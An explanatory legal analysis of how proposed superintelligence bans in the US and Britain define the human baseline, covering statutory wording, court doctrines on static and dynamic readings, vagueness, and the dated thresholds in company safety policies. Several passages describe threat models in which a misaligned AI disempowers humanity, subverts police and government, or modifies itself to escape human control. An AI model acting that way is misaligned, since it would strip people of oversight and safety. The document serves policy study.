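# Fixed-Date and Moving Human Baselines in a Legal Definition of Superintelligence

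## What a superintelligence law compares AI with

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at mental work in general, not only at a single task such as chess. Journalists and researchers distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match but not exceed human reasoning (for example, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The distinction matters in law because legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills about superintelligence, some with long prison terms.

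The main argument for a ban is that people may be unable to control a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) before someone builds superintelligence. They think a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity.

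A ban would make it a crime to develop or deploy such a system. The best-known American proposal, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The regulator would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to stop other countries from building one.

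A law on superintelligence has to tell developers which systems it covers. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* makes the general point that definitions affect whether authorities can enforce a legal framework for advanced AI at all. Superintelligence is hard to define because intelligence has no unit like the gram or the volt. Legislators can measure the computation used to train a system, but the same amount of computation can produce systems of different ability. Scher and colleagues, whose own proposal relies on computation limits, acknowledge that models trained at a given scale become rapidly more capable as algorithms and data improve. A law about ability therefore needs something else to compare systems with, and most drafters have chosen people.

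A human baseline is the human performance with which a law or test compares an AI system. Human performance changes over time, and many people now work with AI tools. A statute that bans systems better than "humans" could therefore cover a system one year but not the next, even if neither the system nor the statute's wording had changed. Drafters can prevent this with a fixed-date baseline, which ties the comparison to people, tools and tasks as they were on a stated date. Or they can accept it and use a moving baseline, which compares the system with people as they are whenever a court or regulator applies the law.

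### The four parts of a human baseline

A human baseline has four parts: the people AI is compared with, the tools they have, the tasks and the date. Drafters can fix each part or let it change over time, and a choice about one does not settle the others.

A superintelligence law may compare AI with the median adult, the best expert in each field or a whole team of experts, and an AI system may surpass these at very different times. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its baseline.

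The rule on tools decides whether the system is compared with an unaided person, who works without AI tools, or an AI-assisted person, who may use them on the task. Even a law that specifies an unaided person needs to list the permitted tools, because an engineer without a calculator is an artificially weak comparison, and an ordinary search engine may contain an AI model. Naming the permitted tools also keeps them fixed. If drafters instead allow whatever members of a profession ordinarily use, the baseline will rise as better tools are released.

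The task basket is the set of tasks and their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human mental abilities, and gave each a weight of ten percent. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both scores depend on the weights. The models of 2025 did well on knowledge tasks and badly at storing long-term memories, so giving knowledge more weight would have put GPT-5 closer to the adult baseline. If a law uses an open phrase like "most domains", whoever runs the test chooses the tasks and weights.

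The reference date is the point in time from which the comparison takes its people, tools and tasks. A statute can set a different date for each. For example, it could take its list of tasks from 2026 but let the human contestants use whatever tools exist on the day of the test, so the tasks would be fixed and the tools moving.

A definition also needs a margin, the amount by which a system must exceed the human baseline before the law applies. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", a large margin that they don't quantify. The bills before the US Congress set much lower margins.

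### The wording of the American proposals

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, defines artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways. A system qualifies if its mental abilities "match or exceed" human ones in "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

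Accounts of the bill differ on whether it bans AI that matches human ability or only AI that exceeds it. The Associated Press, which received the text before other outlets, reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that the ban covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Roll Call also uses "exceeds", and a statement from Sanders's office in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system that merely equals people would be legal under these versions but banned under the "match or exceed" wording in the sponsors' summary. The summary sets out the definition clause by clause, so it is a better guide to the bill than a press paraphrase. Its threshold for superintelligence is where others place AGI, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI that "can match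 or exceed" a well-educated adult.

In that summary, Sanders and Casar settle none of the four parts of the baseline. They describe the people only as "human" and the tasks as a broad range that nobody has listed, and they give no rule on tools and no reference date. They define the AI side more carefully. A system counts if it "can easily be modified" to show the banned capabilities, so a developer cannot escape the law by leaving off an easy improvement. No equivalent rule covers whether a court should assume that the humans also have easy improvements, such as a subscription to last year's AI model.

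The bill might ban a system before anyone reached this comparison. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points to its list of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Since the sponsors stated in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have. Reason is a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, but Schlangen's argument about the word "automate" relies only on the sponsors' own description of current models.

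"Greatly accelerate" also needs a baseline, because acceleration is relative to an earlier pace. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI use in the research itself. If the bill doesn't specify a period for comparison, a developer could compare this year's research with last year's, when AI was already doing much of the work, and report only a modest gain.

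Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but would not ban superintelligence. A developer who deployed such a system without taking part would pay at least $1,000,000 a day. According to the bill's text at Congress.wiki, the programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence, and would develop options for preventing or managing it, which might include nationalization.

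According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, can "match or exceed" people's mental performance in "most domains", and might be able to change itself to escape human control. This definition also has no reference date and no rule on tools. "Most domains" is stricter than "a broad range", but applying it requires a full list of domains.

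A loose human baseline would do less damage in S. 2938 than in the Sanders-Casar bill. S. 2938 uses a computation threshold to decide who has to take part in its programme, so a mistaken comparison with people would lead to a flawed report to Congress, not a prison sentence. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, while a permanent ban would leave far more time for human performance to change from what the drafters had in mind.

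The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a public appeal with no legal force. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Scher and colleagues count tens of thousands of others. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains a separate bill, reproduces this central demand. The demand sets conditions for lifting the ban but no test for which systems the ban covers, so it gives no date for a human baseline and no rule on tools.

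| Text | Comparison | Tasks | Rule on tools | Reference date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (sponsors' summary) | match or exceed "human" performance | a broad range, no list | none | none |
| S. 2938 | match or exceed "human" performance | most domains, no list | none | none |
| 2025 Statement (its demand) | none | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues (their opening description) | substantially smarter than "humans" | all cognitive tasks | none | none |
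| Hendrycks and colleagues (a definition of AGI) | match or exceed a well-educated adult | ten domains, equal weights | none | none |

The last column is empty in every row. Researchers at Google DeepMind have put a date into one of their definitions, but no legislator has yet done the same in these proposals.

### Definitions that use no human score

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security, not by comparison with human performance. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill in May 2026, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament in September. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system is superintelligent if it can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace,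 circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Sobel's version is almost word for word the same, judging by the definition in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm also notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

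This test has no exam or contestants, so the question of whether contestants may use AI does not arise directly. But the abilities of the four authorities also change as their staff and equipment change. A system that could evade the police of 2026 might fail against a police force that had spent four years building AI into its defences. Unless a court read the definition as frozen at the date of enactment, it would have a moving baseline based on institutions instead of experts.

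ControlAI's draft treats combined human and AI work more carefully than the American bills do. It lists four precursor skills: cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, and development of high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal, limited to supplying resources and access at the system's direction, or otherwise too slight to amount to meaningful control. This rule excludes human contributions when assessing the AI. A baseline for unaided people would need a similar rule excluding AI contributions. The draft also measures progress in these skills without comparing the system with people. An improvement is "material" if a qualified evaluator, on the evidence available at the time, would see a meaningful increase in the system's own capacity.

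The treaty draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 takes a similar approach. They open by comparing AI with humans, but the draft's test for superintelligence is whether a system could destroy humanity. Day-to-day enforcement would instead depend on the amount of computation used in training. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would already have covered models well short of superintelligence. They prefer a limit that is too strict because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities.

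An evaluator can give an AI system and a hundred specialists the same problems and compare their scores, but nobody can stage a trial overthrow of a government, let alone of humanity. Evaluators would have to infer from partial evidence whether a system could do it, which is why ControlAI's draft relies so heavily on precursor skills. Sanders and Casar's bill uses both a human baseline and a takeover test, joined by "or", so the baseline makes no difference for a system that could plainly seize power. It determines whether the definition covers a system that is extremely good at intellectual work but shows no sign of being able to take over a country.

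### A system in 2030

Suppose that a superintelligence ban passes in 2026 and nobody amends it. In 2030 a company builds a system that beats every unaided expert in every field, on a broad set of tasks that both sides accept as fair. Experts who use AI tools released in 2029 match it. The system shows no ability to overthrow anything, and the precursor rules can be left aside. Is the system legal under the ban?

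The answer depends on the choice of verb and on the part of the baseline that the American proposals don't specify. The table covers the case where AI tools keep improving and keep helping the experts who use them.

| Human side of the comparison | Result | Ban on systems that "exceed" humans | Ban on systems that "match or exceed" humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided experts | system ahead | illegal | illegal |
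| Experts with the tools of 2026 | system ahead | illegal | illegal |
| Experts with the tools of 2029 | level | legal | illegal |
| Experts with the tools of 2031 | system behind | legal | legal |

The two middle rows differ only in the reference date for tools. In the last row, the system is a year older and unchanged, but it falls outside even the stricter ban because its human competitors now have better software. Someone who fears what a superintelligence could do on its own will find this absurd, since a system that outthinks every unaided person is just as dangerous when people with better software can compete with it. Someone who fears the gap between a system and its human supervisors has a reason to accept it, provided that the supervisors have those tools and that the tools work in their interest.

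The British test would require a further inquiry before a verdict, because equal marks with well-equipped experts are little evidence of whether the system could subvert a well-equipped police force. Under the American wording, the answer would depend on how a judge read the word "human" in a 2026 statute, so the company's lawyers would not know it from the marks alone.

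## How courts read a comparison that has no date

Suppose the 2030 case reaches court under a statute that bans any system that "exceeds human cognitive performance" and gives no date. The judge has to decide whose performance to use. Lawyers call a reference in a statute static if it means the thing as it stood when the legislature passed the law, and dynamic if it means the thing as it changes over time. British drafters often call a dynamic reference ambulatory. A static reading would produce a fixed-date baseline, drawn from the people and tools of 2026, while a dynamic reading would produce a moving one.

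Before choosing, the judge needs to separate the meaning of a word from the facts it applies to. "The tallest building in London" has meant the same thing for centuries but has referred to many different buildings. The distinction matters because courts in the United States and Britain generally refuse to update the meaning of a statute but are much more willing to apply the old meaning to new facts.

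### Wisconsin Central and the meaning of "money"

In 1937 Congress taxed the pay of railroad workers to fund their pensions, and defined that pay as "any form of money remuneration". Some railroads later gave employees stock options, and the government tried to tax those as well. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the options were not taxable because they were not "money remuneration". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that in 1937 people ordinarily used "money" to mean currency that a recognized authority issues as a medium of exchange. He noted that the government's broader definition, anything with a value expressible in money, would include baseball cards and snow globes. He added that the same Congress had taxed "all remuneration" in a companion law for other industries, so it knew how to write a wider tax.

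Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that what counts as money changes. Cowrie shells were once money, gold stopped being a medium of exchange in the United States after 1934, and employers might one day pay wages in Bitcoin. Gorsuch replied that "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment" but that new applications can arise as the world changes. "Money" in the 1937 Act must always mean a medium of exchange, but what qualifies as one may depend on the facts of the day. Electronic transfers of wages would therefore count, even if rare in 1937. Stock did not count because people had never used it as a medium of exchange.

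A judge who follows Gorsuch would keep the 2026 meaning of "human cognitive performance", perhaps "how well people do mental work". But how well people do mental work can change over time. The judge could keep the 2026 meaning and still compare a 2030 system with the people of 2030, so the rule of fixed meaning does not by itself create a fixed-date baseline.

The rule has more effect on tools. Whether an engineer's work with an AI assistant counts as "human performance" depends on what that phrase meant in 2026. If readers then would have excluded the assistant's contribution, even widespread later adoption of AI could not bring it in. Similarly, stock did not count as "money" even though about half of the employees in the case used a method that sold their shares at once and put the cash in their bank accounts. A prosecutor could add that the ban compares artificial intelligence with human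 performance, and that the comparison makes little sense if both sides include AI. The company could answer that many people already did their jobs with AI in 2026 and that nobody called their work nonhuman.

### Jam and the immunity of foreign governments

The 1945 law at issue in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) is closer in form to a superintelligence ban, because it defines one group's legal position by comparison with another's. Congress gave international organizations "the same immunity from suit" as "is enjoyed by foreign governments". In 1945 foreign governments had immunity even when they acted commercially. The State Department withdrew immunity for commercial activities in 1952, and Congress wrote the exception into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976.

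Farmers and fishermen from Gujarat in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, over damage from a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. The corporation claimed the broader immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the 1945 Act gives international organizations the same immunity from suit that foreign governments have today under the 1976 Act. The corporation could still argue that its conduct fell outside the 1976 Act's commercial exception.

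Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, read "the same immunity" as keeping the two groups continuously equal. He also relied on a rule of thumb called the reference canon. When a statute refers to a general subject, courts apply the law on that subject as it exists whenever a question arises. When a statute refers to another law by its title or section number, courts apply that law as it stood when the legislature made the reference. A statute that applied "the law of bankruptcy" would therefore follow changes in bankruptcy law, but one that applied "section 4 of the Bankruptcy Act of 1898" would not. "Human cognitive performance" looks like a general reference, since it names no test, table of scores or year.

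Roberts also drew support from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives all citizens the same right to make contracts and to buy and sell property "as is enjoyed by white citizens". A static reading would have given Black citizens only the rights that white citizens had in 1866, and none that white citizens gained later.

Breyer (2019), the only dissenter in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, agreed with the majority about the 1866 Act but thought that its purpose, equality between citizens, explained the result better than its wording. He argued that no universal rule decides between static and dynamic readings, and that the Court's own cases go both ways. The Court had read "now under Federal jurisdiction" in a 1934 law to cover only the tribes under federal jurisdiction in 1934. But it had read "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, as a phrase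 whose application develops over time. It had even read present-tense verbs as referring to different dates in different cases.

Breyer looked at what Congress wanted the immunity in the 1945 Act to achieve. The United States had just promised broad protection to new bodies such as the United Nations, and the UN's relief agency was buying and shipping billions of pounds of supplies to people the Allies had liberated. Commercial contracts were central to that work. Breyer concluded that "foreign governments" was shorthand for the immunity governments had in 1945, and that Congress had no interest in keeping international organizations equal to governments afterwards. A majority of seven rejected this argument, but a prosecutor in a superintelligence case could still make it. "Human" could likewise be shorthand for a level of ability legislators had in mind in 2026.

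### The British rule that statutes are "always speaking"

British judges presume that a statute is "always speaking", so they take account of changes since Parliament passed it. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, applied the presumption in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 regulated embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then developed cell nuclear replacement, which creates an embryo without fertilization. The claimant, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the new technique was either outside the Act or impossible to license under it. The judges held that the Act covered these embryos and that the regulator could license their creation. They read the words about fertilization as specifying when the Act starts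 to protect an embryo, not how the embryo must be created.

Lord Bingham saw no conflict between the always-speaking rule and the rule that statutory language keeps the meaning it had when Parliament used it. His position is close to Gorsuch's. The legal commentary site Head of Legal instead explains the always-speaking rule as a presumption that legislation normally means what its text means now, which would make it the opposite of American originalism. Bingham's account fits the case outcomes better, because the judges in *Quintavalle* did not need a new definition of "embryo" to cover a new way of making one.

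The UK Supreme Court reached a narrower result for newspapers. News Corp wanted the zero rate of value added tax on "newspapers" to cover the digital editions of The Times and The Sun. Hamblen and Burrows (2023), in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue*, held that "newspapers" in the Value Added Tax Act 1994 did not include digital editions in the disputed period, from 2010 to 2016. They asked what had defined a newspaper at the end of 1975, after which European law barred Britain from extending its zero rates. A newspaper then was printed on a physical material, and the buyer needed no separate device to read it. A newspaper with colour photographs or computer typesetting would still qualify, since those differ from the papers of 1975 only in degree, but they found digital editions different in kind. European law strongly influenced the decision because it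 also required judges to read tax exemptions strictly.

Lord Leggatt agreed with the outcome in *News Corp* but rejected a general presumption in favour of updating. He distinguished four kinds of change:

- **Language.** Judges should ignore later changes in what a word means. A statute of 1487 required a jury of "twelve sad men" when "sad" meant sober and discreet, and nobody should now fill the jury with unhappy people.
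- **Social values.** Judges should apply words such as "reasonable" and "cruel" by present standards, because Parliament can be taken to expect that values will change.
- **Scientific knowledge.** Judges should use the current state of knowledge. In *R v Ireland* the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness.
- **Technology.** A new invention creates no presumption either way. Judges should ask whether it falls within the words, given the purpose of the law.

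Under the Interpretation Act 1978, a British statute that refers to another enactment refers to it as amended, unless a contrary intention appears. The American rule for references by title or section number is the opposite. When drafters want to follow a document that is not legislation, such as a technical standard, they usually write that it applies "as it has effect from time to time". These rules don't settle the 2030 case, because human performance is neither an enactment nor a document.

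The always-speaking rule also matters for Britain's superintelligence bill, whose test depends on the strength of the police and other authorities. A court would very likely consider their strength at the time of the case, not at enactment, just as a law against assaulting police officers protects officers recruited after it passed.

### The 2030 system under each rule

The system in the 2030 case beats every unaided expert and matches experts who use 2029 AI tools. Under a ban on systems that "exceed" human performance, the rules lead to different verdicts.

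| Rule | Human side it favours | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| *Wisconsin Central*: fixed meaning, current facts | people of 2030, with AI tools only if the 2026 meaning included them | legal with the tools, illegal without |
| *Jam* majority: a general reference follows later changes | people of 2030 as they actually work | legal |
| Breyer: purpose decides | people of 2026, if Congress feared the system's own ability | illegal |
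| Hamblen and Burrows: new facts must be of the same kind | people of 2030 with ordinary aids, if AI assistance differs in kind | illegal |
| Lord Leggatt: no presumption for new technology | depends on the purpose of the ban | open |

*Jam* is the company's best authority, but it has two weaknesses here. First, the reference canon concerns references to law, which a judge can look up for any date, whereas human performance has to be measured. Second, the law in *Jam* and the Civil Rights Act both compare two groups in order to treat them alike, but a ban on superintelligence is not meant to keep AI level with people. The company's reading fits best if legislators compared AI with humans because they were concerned about human supervision, not to mark a dangerous level of ability.

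The company could also rely on *Owens v Owens*, a British divorce case that Hamblen and Burrows discuss. The judges had to decide, under wording from 1969, what behaviour a wife could reasonably be expected to live with. Sir James Munby said in the Court of Appeal that the standard was that of a passenger on a London bus in 2017 with an electronic travel card, not one in 1969 with a paper ticket. He updated both the person in the comparison and their equipment. But he was applying a standard of reasonableness, and Leggatt would classify the change as one of social values, which have no bearing on scoring a mathematics paper.

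A British prosecutor could use the newspaper case against the company. An expert with a better calculator differs from the expert of 2026 in degree, but one who passes the whole problem to an AI system and checks the answer arguably differs in kind. That expert also loses the ability when the subscription ends, much as a reader can't read a digital edition without a device. But Hamblen and Burrows took a strict approach because of European tax law, which has no equivalent in a superintelligence ban, and a different court could see AI assistance as the latest in a long series of aids.

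For both Leggatt and Gorsuch, a change in usage after enactment should not change what a statute means. So even if people by 2030 ordinarily use "human performance" to include work done with AI, that should not help the company. Leggatt criticized a 1964 decision, *R v Munks*, for letting a later change in usage narrow a statute. A man had wired a French window to give his wife an electric shock, and the prosecution relied on an 1861 ban on setting any "engine" calculated to cause serious injury. In 1861 "engine" meant any product of human ingenuity, but the appeal judges quashed the conviction because the word had since narrowed to mean a machine.

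The authorities do not supply a ruling, and my view cannot replace one, but I think the prosecutor has the stronger argument about tools and the company has the stronger argument about people.

A court would probably compare the system with the people of 2030 and leave their AI tools out, which would make the system illegal.

### Fair notice for a developer facing prison

Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break their ban. A developer could object that a moving baseline makes the crime unknowable, because the legal limit would shift as other people adopted new tools and the developer might learn where it was only at trial. American courts strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids or lets officials enforce it arbitrarily.

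But a legal standard can change and still be clear enough. The Sherman Act carries prison sentences, and judges have changed their view of what restrains trade as economic thinking has developed. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the Act's criminal provisions in *Nash v. United States* (1913), where Justice Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree as a jury will later estimate it. In *R v Ireland*, the House of Lords upheld a conviction under the 1861 Act for silent phone calls, relying on psychiatric knowledge that the Act's drafters did not have.

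A moving baseline puts developers at risk if it falls. If the baseline includes people's use of AI tools, and those tools keep raising human performance, a system that was legal at its release stays legal. If a court instead compared the system with unaided people, and those people had lost skills since its release, an unchanged system could become illegal. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish past acts under a new law, but this gives little protection to someone who keeps running the system after the facts have changed. A fixed date would remove this risk.

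Adding a date would not remove the vagueness in the rest of the definition. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk it carried. Under an undated superintelligence ban, a judge would have to imagine a typical human, typical tools and a typical "broad range" of tasks before making any comparison, and adding "in 2026" would leave most of that guesswork in place. The Court also said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A definition based on a test in which real experts and the system attempted a published list of tasks would be much closer to those laws.

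Legislators can also protect developers by requiring proof of knowledge. American law treats a drug as illegal if it is substantially similar to one on a list that officials update. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a dealer knew either that the law controlled the substance or which features made it similar to a listed drug. The Court noted that this requirement reduces concern about vagueness. A similar rule for superintelligence would protect a developer who had honestly tested a system and found it below the line. It would also give developers a reason not to test their systems, unless the law required them to.

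Where doubt remains, American courts resolve it in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity, and British judges tend to read criminal statutes strictly. In the 2030 case this favours the comparison with AI-assisted experts. But judges usually turn to lenity only after other methods fail, and concern for public safety can lead them to read a law more broadly. Lord Leggatt recalls in *News Corp* that judges in 1879 convicted a cyclist of driving a "carriage" furiously, under a law older than the bicycle. A year later another court held that a bicycle was not a "carriage" for the purpose of a road toll. Lord Halsbury later explained that a law protecting the public deserves the widest scope, unlike a tax.

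### Leaving the baseline to a regulator after Loper Bright

If AI tools count on the human side, companies that sell them raise the baseline with every release, and the defendant may be one of those companies. A developer could sell last year's model to every expert in a field and then argue that its new system merely keeps up with them. This is more a policy weakness than a constitutional defect, since Congress often attaches legal consequences to facts that private people can change. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court even upheld a statute that applies state criminal law on federal land, including crimes the state creates after Congress passed the statute.

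Congress could instead tell a regulator to measure human performance and publish the result, which would give developers a number to work with before they trained or released a system. But it is uncertain how far courts would accept the regulator's decisions. For four decades, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The government asked for this deference in *Wisconsin Central* and lost because the majority found no ambiguity. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court held that the doctrine violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to decide for themselves what federal statutes mean.

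The decision matters most if Congress leaves the baseline undefined. If the statute refers only to "human cognitive performance" and the regulator issues a rule interpreting this as the performance of experts using current AI tools, a judge could give that view respectful attention and still reject it. Developers who relied on the rule would then have built their systems against the wrong baseline, although their reliance would probably help them at a criminal trial.

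*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, goes further and tells legislators in its introduction that they can no longer leave definitions to agencies after *Loper Bright*. That overstates the holding. The justices said that when a statute validly delegates authority to an agency, "courts must respect the delegation" while making sure that the agency stays within it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Loper Bright Relentless Summary*, 2024). CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also concludes that Congress may still delegate discretion by statute. The handbook is right, though, that a statute's silence is now a poor way to delegate that discretion.

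A clause could require the regulator to test a stated group of experts each year, with stated tools on a stated list of tasks, and to publish their scores as the human baseline. The scores would be findings of fact, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) notes that courts still have to give agency fact-finding significant deference. A developer could challenge the choice of experts as unreasonable, but could not ask a judge to redo the measurement.

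The remaining objection is that only Congress should define crimes. American courts allow Congress to delegate if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, with criminal penalties for making or selling them. The Court did not decide whether criminal cases need more specific guidance than others, because the drug law gave enough either way. It required the Attorney General to find an imminent hazard to public safety and consider listed factors. A clause that named the experts, tools and tasks would give a regulator at least as much guidance. A developer on trial would have good reason to challenge a clause that allowed "any baseline the regulator considers appropriate".

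## Fixing the human baseline at a date

A legislature can write a date into the statute to keep judges and regulators from choosing the human baseline. Let B be the score that people at that date get on the tasks of the time, using the tools of the time, and let m be the margin. The law then covers any system that scores above B + m or, under a "match or exceed" rule with no margin, any system that scores at least B. B and m stay fixed while the statute is in force, so whether the law covers a system changes only if someone changes the system. Under a moving baseline, someone has to measure B again for each case.

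To fix the human baseline, the clause has to state a date, whether the experts may use that year's AI models, how many experts work together, and how long they have.

### Google DeepMind's reference to 2010

The most explicit example is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. The report defines superintelligence by comparison with people, but notes that the human threshold is "a moving target" because better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and having it do the task. No system could then exceed the human baseline, so nothing would count as a superintelligence.

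They therefore fix the comparison at 2010. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that year's technology and "cultural artifacts". It should also finish in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 years of expert work in one year or less. They compare the group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation, and count the best result it could achieve in any arrangement, including one brilliant member working alone.

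Setting the baseline at 2010 prevents the experts from using advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues note that the group could not first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. That remark makes sense only if the experts may invent things during their ten years, so the date seems to fix only the technology they start with. History gives some support to the claim, since the AI field started with the technology of 2010 and by 2020 had built large language models but nothing close to superintelligence.

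The report offers these figures to give the idea "a bit more flavor", not as a legal test. It also considers calling a system superintelligent once human help no longer improves its results, but keeps the dated version. Its definition still specifies more than the American bills do, since it gives the size of the group, the time allowed, the tools and a margin of speed, though it doesn't list tasks.

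### Dates in the safety policies of AI companies

Large AI developers publish policies describing which abilities in a new model would call for stronger safeguards. Their staff use AI at work every day, so they ran into the problem of the human baseline before most legislators did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two dates, one of them for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold in that category if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the comparison is with someone who has search engines, libraries and scientific software but no capable chatbot. Without the date, OpenAI could compare each new model with what novices already had, including its own previous model.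 It might then find that every release added little, even though a novice with the newest model could do far more than a novice in 2021.

OpenAI measures AI research capability against a 2024 baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the same researchers in 2024. The higher "Critical" threshold covers full automation of AI research. One sign of it is a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024.

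OpenAI does not appear to have replaced these thresholds, and no third version of the Preparedness Framework seems to be public. When it published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way after the company's Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But on 1 September, OpenAI still used the framework in *Path to Astra* and classed Astra as its first model to meet that threshold.

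Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the human baseline by a year for weapons and by a condition for research. A model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world in which the best AI models available are those of 2023.

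For AI research, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The earlier rate is the fastest the company has seen over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions", or the rate it would expect without them, whichever is higher. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81, because it contains two normal years of progress.

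Anthropic's February 2026 version did name years, requiring AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic rewrote the sentence in April because readers could take it to mean either doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled productivity of researchers. Naming the years could not resolve this ambiguity about what to measure. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

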